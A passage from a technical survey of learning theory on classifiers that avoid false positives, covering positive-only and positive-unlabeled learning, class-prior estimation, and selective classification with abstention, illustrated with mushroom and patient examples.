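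If these plans exist, the learner draws its examples, asks the questions, and accepts the cases that every hypothesis consistent with the answers accepts. It makes no false positives, because the true rule is consistent with the answers. With at most q questions, there are at most 2^((n+1)(q+1)) different sets of questions and answers, so the learner can return at most that many rules. The counting argument for finite classes then shows that on the order of (nq + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to limit the type II error.

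Conversely, Hanneke and colleagues turn a successful learner into a plan. They run the learner on random draws from the given examples, and its questions certify a constant fraction of those examples. They repeat this on the remaining examples until the whole set is certified, which takes at most a number of rounds proportional to n.

Linear rules become learnable when the learner can ask whether any point it chooses is safe. In the plane, the learner forms the convex hull of its safe examples. For each corner of the hull, it extends the two edges that meet there and adds a third line to make a triangle around the hull. At the corner closest to the true boundary, the extended edges lead away from the boundary, so the triangle can lie entirely on the safe side. The learner checks each triangle by asking about its three corners. If all three are safe, the whole triangle is safe, because the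 safe region is a half-plane. The learner accepts the first triangle that passes. Triangles have a small VC dimension, unlike polygons with unlimited corners, so the learner needs only finitely many examples.

The problem with one unknown dangerous case remains unlearnable, because each answer that a case is safe rules out only one possibility. Linear rules become unlearnable again if both the cases and the queries are limited to yes-or-no attributes, because for every combination of attributes, some linear rule rejects only that combination. The method for ordinary space avoids this by querying intermediate points, such as a case in which an attribute is half present. Whether queries help therefore depends on whether anyone can produce and test the queried cases. For infinite domains in general, the exact criterion for learning with queries is still unknown.

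### Returning a rule from the class

A user may want the learned rule to have the same form as the hypotheses, for example a single straight boundary instead of a polygon. A proper learner always returns a hypothesis from its class. Natarajan showed that a proper learner can avoid false positives only if the closure of every finite set of safe examples is in the class. He conjectured that this condition is also necessary for proper learners that are allowed some false positives.

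*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) refuted the conjecture. Its learners learn from safe examples only and must keep the overall error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They may therefore accept some dangerous cases, as long as the probability that a case is both dangerous and accepted stays within ε. This guarantee is much weaker than the closure algorithm's, especially when dangerous cases are rare.

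In their counterexample, the cases are the positive integers. One hypothesis accepts only case 1, another accepts only case 2, and for each i ≥ 3 there is a hypothesis that accepts 1, 2 and i. If the examples include 1 and 2 and nothing else, the closure is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. A proper learner must therefore either reject an observed safe case or accept a third case without evidence.

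The learner of Ben-David and colleagues returns {1, 2, i} if it has seen some i ≥ 3. If all but a few examples are 1s, it returns {1}, and if all but a few are 2s, it returns {2}. Otherwise it picks M at random from a list of N numbers that starts at 3, and returns {1, 2, M}. It accepts any particular dangerous case with probability at most 1/N, so the expected joint false positive rate is at most 1/N. By Markov's inequality, the rate exceeds ε with probability at most 1/(Nε). With N = 400, it exceeds 5% in at most 5% of training runs.

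Randomizing makes a bad choice unlikely but no less harmful. If M happens to be a dangerous case that makes up half the population, the classifier will accept it every time it appears.

The general condition, uniform exterior separability, requires that such lists always exist, with a length that depends only on η. For every η > 0 there must be a number M(η) such that, for every finite set of safe examples that some hypothesis accepts, there are M(η) hypotheses that all accept the examples, and at most a fraction η of them accept any given case outside the closure. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a class has a proper learner exactly when it meets this condition and has finite VC dimension.

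If the lists exist, the learner picks a hypothesis from one of them at random, with η of order εδ. The finite VC dimension limits how many safe cases the learner misses, and the list limits the expected false positives. Something like the lists is also necessary. Suppose half the population is a case x outside the closure of a set of examples, and the other half is spread evenly over those examples. Some hypothesis accepts the examples and rejects x, so x may be dangerous. The learner's data look the same whichever x was chosen, so it must accept each possible x with low probability. Its random outputs therefore nearly satisfy the condition, and because the VC dimension is finite, a list of bounded length can replace them.

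A class with only two hypotheses can violate the condition. Let one accept cases 0 and 1, and the other accept 0 and 2. If every example is 0, the closure algorithm accepts only 0. A proper learner must output a hypothesis from the class, so if it accepts 0 it must also accept 1 or 2, and no list can keep both of them rare. This requirement makes an easy problem unlearnable.

A learner may also need randomness. Suppose each hypothesis accepts case 1 and one other case, *a*. If every example is 1, a randomized learner can pick *a* at random from a long list. A deterministic learner always makes the same choice for a given number of 1s, and it fails whenever that choice is a common dangerous case. In the earlier example with cases 1 and 2, however, a deterministic learner can succeed by using the number of 1s in the sample as M, because this number varies enough between samples to replace the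 random draw.

Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (November 2026), constructed a class of VC dimension 2 for which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that a deterministic proper learner exists. This happens only on enormous infinite domains. On every countable domain, which includes all data that a computer can store, a deterministic proper learner exists exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and uniform exterior separability, and contains the closure of each single case that some hypothesis accepts.

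### Adding a smoothness assumption

The impossibility proofs rely on a dangerous case that is common in the population but that the learner has no information about. Lee and colleagues rule this out by giving the learner unlabeled cases from a reference distribution. They assume that any set of cases with probability r under the reference distribution has probability at most r^(1/q)/σ in the population, where σ ≤ 1 and q ≥ 1 are known. If half the reference cases come from the population and the rest from anywhere else, the assumption holds with σ = 1/2 and q = 1.

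Under these values, a single dangerous case that makes up half the population must make up at least a quarter of the reference distribution. The learner will see it repeatedly there and never among the safe examples, which is evidence that it is dangerous.

With this assumption, every class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including linear rules. Learning requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/(εσ)^(2q) examples, up to logarithmic factors. For ε = 0.05 and σ = 1/2, the factor 1/(εσ)^(2q) is 1,600 when q = 1 but 2.56 million when q = 2, so a poor reference distribution can greatly increase the number of examples needed. The learner may return a rule from outside the class, and its guarantee again limits overall error but does not rule out false positives. The guarantee also does not cover dangers that never occur in the reference distribution, because the assumption implies that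 they never occur in the population either.

### When no hypothesis fits

All the results so far assume that the true rule is in the class. Without this assumption, the closure algorithm can fail badly, and more data can make it worse. In the running example, no threshold separates the safe scores from the dangerous ones. The closure algorithm accepts every score at or above that of the lowest safe example. With 351 safe examples, that lowest score is typically about −0.9 and the type I error is about 81%. With a hundred times as many, they are typically about −2.1 and 98%. The safe examples can't reveal the problem, because the learned rule accepts all of them.

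Cohen, Mansour and colleagues study what a learner can still achieve with safe examples in a related problem in *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning* (2024). Each input has a set of correct items, and the learner must predict the whole set. An input might be a patient, and the correct items the drugs that patient tolerates. For each input, the training data contain one item drawn uniformly at random from the correct set. The precision loss is the average share of predicted items that are wrong, and the recall loss is the average share of correct items that are missing. A wrong item corresponds to a false positive, but the precision loss is not the type I error because it divides by the number of items predicted.

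If the true rule is in a finite class H, on the order of log(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to make both losses at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. One successful method keeps the hypotheses that contain every observed item and picks the one under which the data are most likely. Sampling is assumed to be uniform, so if a hypothesis predicts 20 items for an input, each has probability 1/20 of being the one observed. A rule that predicts everything also fits the data, but it makes each observation very unlikely. The uniform sampling assumption therefore partly replaces dangerous examples as a way to steer the learner away from rules that are too broad.

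Cohen and colleagues prove that when no hypothesis is correct, no learner can guarantee the usual agnostic goal, a loss within ε of the best in the class. They measure a hypothesis by the average of its precision and recall losses, and construct a class of two hypotheses for which any learner can be forced to have an expected loss of at least 1.05 times the best, however much data it has. Suppose each input has a huge number of correct items, and one hypothesis predicts a single correct item while another predicts a single wrong one. The sample will almost never contain either item, so the learner can't tell which hypothesis is right.

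A multiplicative guarantee is still possible. With on the order of log(|H|/δ)/ε² examples, the learner's average loss is at most five times that of the best hypothesis in the class, plus ε. If the best hypothesis has an average loss of 2%, the bound is about 10%, but if its loss is 20% or more, the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The smallest achievable factor is between 1.05 and 5.

That guarantee is of little use to someone who wants no wrong items. Suppose a hypothesis predicts only correct items but misses half of them. Its average loss is 25%, and five times that is more than 100%, so the guarantee gives no protection. Cohen and colleagues show that a learner can still match this hypothesis if the sets of correct items have bounded size. The learner scores each hypothesis on each observed item. The score is 1 divided by the number of items the hypothesis predicts for that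 input, or 0 if the observed item isn't one of them. Hypotheses that predict only correct items have the highest expected score, and the learner can pick the one among them that misses the fewest correct items.

The amount of data needed depends on how far the other hypotheses fall below the highest score. If no input has more than ten correct items, a hypothesis with a precision loss of 5% scores at least 0.005 below the highest. Detecting a gap of that size takes on the order of 40,000 × log(|H|/δ) examples. If the sets of correct items can be arbitrarily large, the gap can be arbitrarily small, and no fixed number of examples is enough.

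## Adding unlabeled data to verified safe examples

A learner without labeled dangerous examples can often collect unlabeled cases. For example, a forager with 300 mushrooms that an expert has confirmed as edible can also pick a basketful that nobody has identified. Learning from two such samples is called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. As with unlabeled cases from a reference distribution, every class of finite VC dimension is then learnable, but the guarantee covers only the overall error. The guarantee also depends on how people chose the cases they verified.

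The usual assumption is that every safe case has the same chance of being verified, so the verified examples are a random sample of all safe cases. Bekker and Davis (2018) call this "selected completely at random" in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. The unlabeled sample should represent the whole population. If 900 of 1,000 mushrooms are edible and the expert sets aside 300 confirmed ones, the edible share of the rest falls from 90% to 86% (600 of 700), so the calculations below assume that the learner draws the unlabeled cases separately from the full population.

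### Accepting as few unlabeled cases as possible

In *Partially Supervised Classification of Text Documents* (2002), Liu, Lee and colleagues analyzed a simple procedure for the realizable setting. Among the hypotheses that accept every verified example, the learner picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases.

To see why this works, let π be the share of safe cases in the population. For any hypothesis,

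joint false positive rate = (share of cases accepted) − π + (joint false negative rate).

The verified examples keep the joint false negative rate small, because a hypothesis that rejects many safe cases is unlikely to accept every verified example. The true rule also accepts every verified example, and the chosen hypothesis accepts no more unlabeled cases than the true rule does. Its joint false positive rate is therefore at most its joint false negative rate, up to sampling error. This doesn't require knowing π, the share of the population that the true rule accepts.

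In the problem with one unknown dangerous case, the closure of the safe examples accepts almost nothing new. If the dangerous case makes up a tenth of the population, it makes up about a tenth of the unlabeled sample and never appears among the verified examples. The rule that rejects this case accepts about 10% fewer unlabeled cases than the rule that accepts everything, so the learner picks the rule that rejects it. If the dangerous case is too rare to appear in the sample, the learner may accept it, but the overall error stays small.

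The procedure needs on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε verified examples, and as many unlabeled cases, to reach an overall error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Like any bound on the overall error, this guarantees only that the type I error is at most ε/(1 − π). If ε = 0.01 and a tenth of the population is dangerous, the bound allows a type I error of up to 10%.

Finding the hypothesis that accepts the fewest unlabeled cases can be computationally hard, so Liu and colleagues used a heuristic for classifying text. They hid some verified documents among the unlabeled ones as "spies" and trained a classifier to tell the two samples apart. They then treated unlabeled documents that scored lower than the spies as probable members of the other class.

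### How much data is necessary

Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, proved that these sample sizes are close to the best possible. In the realizable setting with random verification, any learner needs on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε verified examples, however many unlabeled cases it has.

The number of unlabeled cases needed depends on the claw number h. This is the largest h for which there are arbitrarily large sets of cases where, for any h cases in the set, some hypothesis rejects only those h. For linear rules in the plane, h = 1, because a line can separate any one of a set of points on a circle from the others, but any five points include a pair that no line can separate from the other three. A class cannot be learned from safe examples alone exactly when h is at least 1, and the learner then needs on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε unlabeled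 cases.

The unlabeled cases must also come from the right population. Suppose the population is half type A, which is safe, and half type C, which is dangerous, but half of the unlabeled sample is type B, which is safe and never occurs in the population. The true rule accepts A and B, which make up 75% of the unlabeled sample. A hypothesis that accepts A and C agrees with every verified example and accepts only 50% of the unlabeled sample, so the learner would choose it and accept every dangerous case.

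Lee and colleagues' smoothness assumption allows this kind of mismatch, so they use a different procedure, Pessimistic-ERM, which repeatedly solves a constrained problem. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives faster algorithms for unlabeled data from a normal distribution. If k linear rules on n measurements bound the safe region, the running time grows roughly as n to the power log(k/ε). In earlier methods, the exponent was a polynomial in 1/ε even for a single linear rule.

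### Choosing which cases to ask about

A learner can sometimes choose which unlabeled cases an expert examines. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) considers an expert who confirms a safe case with probability ω and otherwise gives no answer. Silence can therefore mean either that the case is dangerous or that the expert failed to recognize a safe one.

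The learner asks only about cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, and it drops every hypothesis that rejects a confirmed case. If it knows π, it first drops the hypotheses that accept noticeably more than a share π of the unlabeled cases. Each remaining hypothesis then has a joint false positive rate at most slightly above its joint false negative rate, and the confirmed cases reduce the false negative rate.

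Up to smaller terms, the number of questions grows as θ²d ln(1/ε)/ω. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much of the population similar hypotheses can disagree about, and it is 2 for threshold rules on a continuous score. Lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% increases the number of questions by about half, whereas a learner that asks about random cases needs about ten times as many as it did at 1%.

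A learner that doesn't know the safe share π can search for it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. When the expert confirms few of the disputed cases, π must lie in the lower half of the range. The search adds a number of questions that grows as 1/π² but doesn't depend on ε. The analysis assumes that the problem is realizable and that no single case has positive probability. If a common case gets no answer, asking about it again may reveal nothing new.

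### Estimating the error when the safe share is known

When no hypothesis fits the data, the learner can't require a hypothesis to accept every verified example. But if it knows π, it can estimate the overall error of each hypothesis. Let p be the share of unlabeled cases that a hypothesis accepts, and s the share of safe cases it accepts, which the learner estimates from the verified sample. The overall error is p − π + 2π(1 − s).

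Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama turned this idea into a method for training with general loss functions in 2014 and 2015.

 

Let ℓ₁ be the loss on a case if its true class is safe and ℓ₀ the loss if it is dangerous. Their estimate is

π × (average ℓ₁ on verified cases) + (average ℓ₀ on unlabeled cases) − π × (average ℓ₀ on verified cases).

The last term removes what the safe cases contribute to the middle term, so on average the estimate equals the true expected loss. If the loss counts mistakes, the last two terms together equal p − πs, the joint false positive rate.

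This estimate of the joint false positive rate can be negative, although the true rate can't. A large neural network may memorize its training data, accepting every verified example and rejecting every unlabeled one. Then p = 0 and s = 1, so the estimate is −π. Kiryo and colleagues (2017) made the method usable with neural networks by replacing negative values with zero, but a zero produced this way isn't evidence that the network rejects new dangerous cases.

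Much of the later research dealt with estimating π. Mansouri and Ben-David proved that a learner that knows π needs on the order of d/ε² examples of each kind, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best hypothesis. A learner that doesn't know π can't always come close. Suppose all cases look the same, and either 90% or 10% of them are safe. The verified and unlabeled samples are identical in both situations, and whether the learner accepts or rejects, its error is 90% in one of the two situations, where the best possible error is 10%.

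They also showed that a learner need not do worse than this ratio. By minimizing p + (1 − s), it can keep its error close to max(π, 1 − π)/min(π, 1 − π) times the best hypothesis's error. For π = 0.9 the factor is 9, so if the best hypothesis errs on 1% of cases, the bound is about 9%. If the learner erred on 9% of cases and all those errors were false positives, its type I error would be 90%, because only 10% of cases are negative.

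A good guess at π reduces overall error nearly as well as the true value. If the true share is 0.90 and the learner uses 0.88, the factor is only about 1.05. The type I error is far more sensitive to errors in the guess.

### Calculating the type I error

The accepted unlabeled cases are a mixture of safe and dangerous ones, so p = πs + (1 − π) × (type I error). Therefore

type I error = (p − πs)/(1 − π).

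Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use this identity to correct performance figures that count every unlabeled case as negative. Suppose a classifier accepts 88% of unlabeled cases and 97% of safe ones. Its type I error then depends heavily on π:

| Share of safe cases π | Type I error |
|---|---|
| 0.907 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 7% |
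| 0.88 | 22% |
| 0.85 | 37% |

When π is around 0.90, lowering it by one percentage point raises the estimated type I error by about nine points. Sampling errors in p and s grow by similar factors, because the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by a small one. Even if the learner knows that π is exactly 0.90, testing the classifier on 10,000 new unlabeled cases and 10,000 new verified safe cases gives a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would require about 130,000 of each. About 650 labeled dangerous cases would give the same precision.

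### Why the data give only an upper limit on the safe share

The type I error can't be negative, so π is at most p/s for every classifier. In the example, π can't exceed 0.88/0.97 ≈ 0.907. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) derives this bound and adds margins for sampling error. The smallest p/s over all possible classifiers is the largest safe share that fits the data.

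*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that if a share π of safe cases fits the data, so does cπ for any c between 0 and 1, provided that the remaining (1 − c)π of the population consists of dangerous cases that look exactly like safe ones. For example, a sample of verified edible mushrooms can't rule out toxic mushrooms that look the same.

The upper limit equals the true share only under irreducibility, which requires that the dangerous distribution not be a mixture containing the safe one. The running example satisfies this condition, since the ratio of dangerous to safe density falls to zero at high scores. The condition fails for the forager who judges mushrooms by color. In that example, 2% of toxic mushrooms and 50% of edible ones are brown, 8% and 30% are mottled, and the rest are white. If 80% of mushrooms are edible, 40.4% of the unlabeled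 ones are brown, and the upper limit on π is 0.404/0.5 = 0.808, slightly above the true share of 0.8.

Using 0.808 for π instead of the true 0.80 makes the type I error of accepting only brown mushrooms appear to be zero, when it is really 2%. The error of accepting both brown and mottled mushrooms appears to be 7.1% when it is really 10%, so a forager with a cap of 8% would wrongly accept both. In general, overestimating π makes the type I error look too low whenever the classifier accepts safe cases more often than unlabeled ones. If the upper limit on π is used as the estimate, the classifier that sets that limit always appears to make no false positives.

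*Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) makes π unique by choosing the value for which the two distributions differ most. This convention assumes away the dangerous cases that are hardest to recognize. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that irreducibility fails whenever every case has at least some fixed probability of being dangerous. If even the safest-looking cases are dangerous 1% of the time, the upper limit is π/0.99, so a true share of 0.891 looks like 0.90. In the example with p = 0.88 and s = 0.97, the type I error is then 14% instead of the apparent 7%.

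Irreducibility doesn't solve the problem for finite samples. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes that any estimate of π can converge arbitrarily slowly. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for continuous data, no useful lower confidence limit on π can hold for all distributions. Without further assumptions, the learner in the example therefore can't rule out a π close to zero, which would put the type I error close to 88%.

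Outside knowledge can help determine π. Bekker and Davis list several assumptions stronger than irreducibility, one of which is that some recognizable group of cases is entirely safe. For a classifier that accepts only that group, p/s equals π. In the realizable setting the two classes don't overlap, so the procedure of Liu and colleagues works even when π is unknown.

An expert could also label a random sample of the population to estimate π. With 1,000 labels and a true π of 0.90, the estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point, and an error of that size moves the calculated type I error by about 8.5 points. But about 100 of the labeled cases would be dangerous, and testing the classifier directly on those would estimate the type I error with a standard error of only about 2.6 points.

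### Verified dangerous examples are more useful

The difficulty disappears if the verified sample consists of dangerous cases, because the share of them that a classifier accepts directly estimates its type I error. The learner picks the classifier that accepts the most unlabeled cases while keeping this error within the cap.

This also minimizes the type II error. Let f₀, f₁ and f be the densities of dangerous, safe and unlabeled cases, and let π be the share of unlabeled cases that are safe. Then f/f₀ = (1 − π) + πf₁/f₀. The ratios f/f₀ and f₁/f₀ therefore rank cases in the same order, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best rule for telling dangerous cases from unlabeled ones is also the best rule for telling dangerous cases from safe ones. The learner needs to know only that π is above zero.

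Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for finite samples and a class of finite VC dimension, the type I error exceeds α by at most a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. For the type II error, that margin is divided by π. The learner may therefore reject too many safe cases when they are rare, but the bound on the catastrophic error is no weaker.

With verified safe examples, the same method caps the type II error instead. A learner can require a rule to accept a share s of safe cases, such as 90%, and then pick the rule that accepts the smallest share p of unlabeled cases. That rule also has the lowest type I error for that s, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe cases (π) in the unlabeled data. The learner can thus find the best rule at each s, but it can't tell which of those rules meet the cap on type I error.

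Medical records often provide the more useful kind of labeled example, verified dangerous cases. If the catastrophic error is sending a sick patient home, the diagnosed patients are those cases. Bekker and Davis note that medical records usually list the diseases doctors have found, and that a patient without a diagnosis isn't necessarily healthy.

### When people verify only the easy cases

People seldom choose at random which cases to verify. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which safe cases that resemble dangerous ones are less likely to be verified. An expert may confirm at a glance that distinctive mushrooms are safe and leave the doubtful ones unverified.

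The classifier then appears to accept more safe cases than it does. Suppose p = 0.88 and π = 0.90, and the classifier accepts 97% of the verified examples but only 94% of all safe cases. The identity gives a type I error of 7%, but the true rate is 34%. If the learner also estimates π from the verified examples, the error estimate can instead be too high, because safe cases unlike the verified ones appear to come from the dangerous distribution.

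Biased verification can also cause the procedure of Liu and colleagues to accept dangerous cases. Suppose 60% of the population is safe and easy to recognize, 25% is safe but never verified, and 15% is dangerous. The true rule accepts 85% of unlabeled cases. If another hypothesis accepts only the easy and dangerous cases, it fits every verified example but accepts just 75% of unlabeled cases, so the procedure selects it over the true rule. The closure of the verified examples would still contain no dangerous case.

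Mansouri and Ben-David measure the bias by a weight ratio r. The set of cases on which any two hypotheses disagree must have a share of the verified distribution that is at least r times its share of all safe cases. In the realizable setting, the procedure needs on the order of d/(rε) verified examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of unlabeled cases stays the same. If some safe cases are underrepresented by a factor of ten, the learner needs about ten times as many verified examples. If a whole group is never verified, r can be zero, in which case the bound gives no guarantee.

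Verified examples may also include kinds that never occur in the population, such as farmed mushrooms. Mansouri and Ben-David handle this by dividing the space of k measurements into small boxes and discarding the verified examples in any box that contains no unlabeled case. They assume that cases within a distance γ of each other have the same label. The number of boxes is about (√k/γ)ᵏ, and the number of unlabeled cases needed grows at least as fast. If γ = 0.1 and each measurement is scaled to between 0 and 1, there are about 200 boxes for two measurements and 10¹⁵ for ten.

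If each safe case's chance of being verified is known, weighting every verified example by the inverse of that chance corrects the bias. Weighting can't correct for safe cases that have no chance of being verified. When the verified examples come from the unlabeled data set itself and experts have confirmed 95% of the cases of some kind as safe, at least 95% of that kind are safe, regardless of how the experts chose which cases to verify.

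Biased verification also weakens the direct cap from verified dangerous cases. Suppose 60% of sick patients have clear symptoms, but 90% of diagnosed patients do. A rule that sends home 1% of sick patients with clear symptoms and 20% of those without has an apparent type I error of 2.9%, below a cap of 5%, but its true type I error is 8.6%.

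## Abstaining whenever consistent hypotheses disagree

A learner with correctly labeled examples of both classes can avoid both kinds of error if its hypothesis class contains the true rule and it may abstain. It predicts only when every hypothesis in the version space, the set of hypotheses consistent with the examples, gives the same answer. The true rule is in the version space, so every prediction is correct. This is usually called perfect selective classification, and its drawback is measured by the share of cases on which the learner abstains.

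### Reliable and useful learning

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, used the idea to stop errors from accumulating. Learning an arbitrary logical formula from examples is probably intractable, so they let a teacher break the formula into simple parts and teach one part per lesson. Their example is the definition of a dependent in US tax law. The learner might first learn "my child or my parent", then "under 19 or in college", and later combine the two. In each lesson the teacher labels only the current part, so the learner has to work out the values of the earlier parts itself. If it gets one wrong, it learns later parts from a false value.

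Rivest and Sloan's learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples for a part, instead of choosing one. If the candidates for an earlier part disagree about an example, the learner discards that example. The finished program answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They call a learner reliable if its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong. It is also useful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of cases. Because the program keeps a separate list of candidates for each part, it can also show which part led to an "I don't know", and the learner can ask for more examples of that part.

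### Why no other rule with certain zero error covers more

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the same principle for a single hypothesis class and named it the consistent selective strategy. They proved that any other rule guaranteed to make no errors predicts on the same cases or fewer.

Suppose a rival learner makes a prediction on a new case x even though two hypotheses in the version space disagree about x. One of them contradicts the prediction, and that hypothesis may be the true rule. The population may also consist of the training cases plus x, with x having some small probability. The same training sample can arise from this population, and the rival learner would then err on x, so it cannot guarantee zero error.

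A learner that abstains whenever consistent hypotheses disagree makes no errors on the cases it answers, wherever those cases come from, but a single wrong training label can eliminate the true rule and void this guarantee.

A user who cares only about false positives can treat abstention as rejection, and accept a case only if every hypothesis in the version space accepts it. This is the closure algorithm with dangerous examples added. Its false negatives are the safe cases about which the hypotheses disagree, so any bound on abstention also bounds the joint false negative rate. Abstention is still useful as a separate answer if someone can examine the doubtful cases. A forager could throw away the mushrooms that every hypothesis rejects and send only the doubtful ones to a laboratory.

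### The price of certainty for finite classes

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (1/m)((ln 2) · min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses and |X| the number of possible cases. With 1,000 hypotheses, at least as many possible cases, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner predicts on at least 93% of cases. An ordinary learner that picks any hypothesis in the version space predicts on every case, and its error rate is at most (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/m, or about 0.1%. Going by these bounds, the abstaining learner gives up as many as 70 predictions for each error it avoids.

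The bounds differ because the proof for ordinary learning counts single hypotheses, while the proof for abstaining counts sets of them. An ordinary learner fails only if a hypothesis with a high error rate survives, and there are at most |H| of those. The abstaining learner fails if a set of hypotheses survives whose members disagree about more than a fraction ε of cases. Any example on which they disagree eliminates at least one of them, so the whole set survives only if its members agree on all m examples. This has probability at most e^(−εm), the same limit as for a single hypothesis in ordinary learning. There are up to 2^|H| such sets, so the probability of failure is at most 2^|H| e^(−εm), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. It therefore contains |H| ln 2 where the ordinary bound contains ln |H|. If there are fewer possible cases than hypotheses, the proof can instead count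 the regions of disagreement, since there are at most 2^|X| of them.

Rivest and Sloan had used a cruder argument. If each of K surviving candidates is wrong on at most ε/K of cases, they disagree on at most ε of cases. But ensuring this takes (K/ε)(ln K + ln(1/δ)) examples, or about 142,000 for the coverage that El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee with 10,000.

No proof could replace |H| in the bound with its logarithm. Suppose 90% of mushrooms belong to a common edible kind and the other 10% are spread evenly over 1,000 rare kinds, exactly one of which is toxic. The class has one hypothesis for each rare kind that could be the toxic one. After 10,000 examples, there is a 37% chance that the toxic kind hasn't appeared. In that case, about 368 rare kinds are still unseen, and the learner must abstain on all of them, which make up 3.7% of the population. An ordinary learner would name one of the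 368 as toxic and be wrong about at most two kinds, or 0.02% of cases. But it would almost certainly name the wrong kind, and it would then accept the toxic one every time. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class of this type to show that their bound is tight up to a constant factor.

### Thresholds, arcs and normal clouds

Infinite classes can give much better or much worse results than this. With threshold rules, the learner abstains only on scores between the highest-scoring dangerous example and the lowest-scoring safe one. An argument from Hanneke bounds the share of cases in that gap. If we draw m + 1 examples and set one aside at random, it can fall in the gap left by the others only if it is the highest dangerous or lowest safe example of all m + 1. The chance of that is at most 2/(m + 1). A learner with 999 examples therefore abstains on at most 0.2% of cases on average, whatever the distribution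 of scores.

For other classes, the 2 becomes the average size of the smallest subset of the examples that leaves the same version space as all of them. With linear rules on two measurements, this subset can be the entire sample. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the safe cases on one circular arc and the dangerous cases on another, with the arcs curving toward each other like the brackets in ")(". The arcs come from circles of radius 1.4 and are nowhere closer than about 1.2, so many lines separate the classes perfectly. But for any new case on either arc, some line puts that case on the wrong side and still classifies every training example correctly. The learner therefore abstains on every new case, however large the sample. An ordinary linear learner with a large sample would make almost no errors on the same data, because the VC dimension is only 3. Unlike the learner in the earlier example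 of safe cases on a circle, the abstaining learner here has plenty of dangerous examples, but they don't reduce its abstentions.

Coverage recovers if most examples lie inside their class's convex hull. Suppose the cases come from a mixture of a fixed number of normal distributions and some linear rule labels them all correctly. Then only examples at the corners of each class's hull can affect the version space. Every example on the arcs is a corner, but for the mixture, with n measurements per case, the expected number of corners grows only as (log m)^(n − 1). By Hanneke's argument, the expected share of abstentions is on the order of (log m)^(n − 1)/m. El-Yaniv and Wiener's own bound, which holds with high probability, has a higher power of the logarithm.

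This recovery works only for a few measurements. With a million examples, and ignoring constants, (log m)^(n − 1)/m is about 0.001% for two measurements and 3.6% for five, but it exceeds 100% for seven and so provides no guarantee.

### The disagreement coefficient

Hanneke gave the exact definition of the disagreement coefficient θ, which also affects how many questions a learner must ask an expert. It is based on all the hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a fraction r of cases, and on the share of cases where at least two of those hypotheses disagree. θ is the largest value of that share divided by r, over all r above some minimum r₀.

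For thresholds on a continuous score, the boundaries of these hypotheses can lie up to a fraction r of cases above or below the true one. Together the hypotheses disagree on a fraction 2r of cases, so θ = 2. On the two arcs, each line that cuts off a single new case differs from the true rule on a tiny fraction of cases, but together such lines disagree on every case. θ is then about 1/r₀, which grows without limit as r₀ shrinks.

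After m examples, every hypothesis in the version space is wrong on at most about r = (d ln m)/m of cases, so the learner abstains on at most about θr of cases. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, proved a converse. If a hypothesis differs from the true rule on at most 1/m of cases, then with probability at least 1/4 none of those cases appear in the sample. When that happens, the learner can't tell the two apart and has to abstain wherever they differ. A learner that rarely abstains is therefore possible only if θ is small.

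The largest θ that any population can produce is the star number of the class. This is the size of the largest set of cases for which the class contains one hypothesis and, for each case, a second hypothesis that disagrees with the first on that case and agrees with it on the rest of the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for linear rules. The criterion for learning from safe examples alone used a one-sided version of this number, in which the first hypothesis accepts every case in the set.

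### Checking one case at a time

The learner can decide whether to abstain on a new case without mapping the whole region of disagreement. For linear rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener run two tests, one with the case added to the training data as safe and one with it added as dangerous, to see whether a linear rule can still separate the classes. The learner abstains if both labels allow separation, and predicts the label if only one does. Linear separability can be tested quickly, so this is practical even for large samples.

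A learner that only has to avoid false positives needs only one of the two tests. It accepts a case if labeling that case dangerous makes linear separation impossible. But if no linear rule fits the training data, separation is always impossible and the learner would accept everything, so it must first check that some linear rule fits the training data.

### Trading errors for coverage

A learner can also predict on some of the doubtful cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the resulting choice the risk–coverage trade-off, where risk is the error rate among the cases on which the classifier predicts. In their simplest scheme, the learner picks one consistent hypothesis and follows it on each doubtful case with probability q. All its errors fall on doubtful cases, so

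risk = q × (error rate of the hypothesis)/coverage.

If the hypotheses disagree about 7% of cases and the chosen one has an error rate of 0.1%, then q = 1/2 gives coverage of 96.5% and risk of about 0.05%. Where the hypotheses disagree, about 1.4% of the chosen one's predictions are wrong, which is much higher than its overall error rate.

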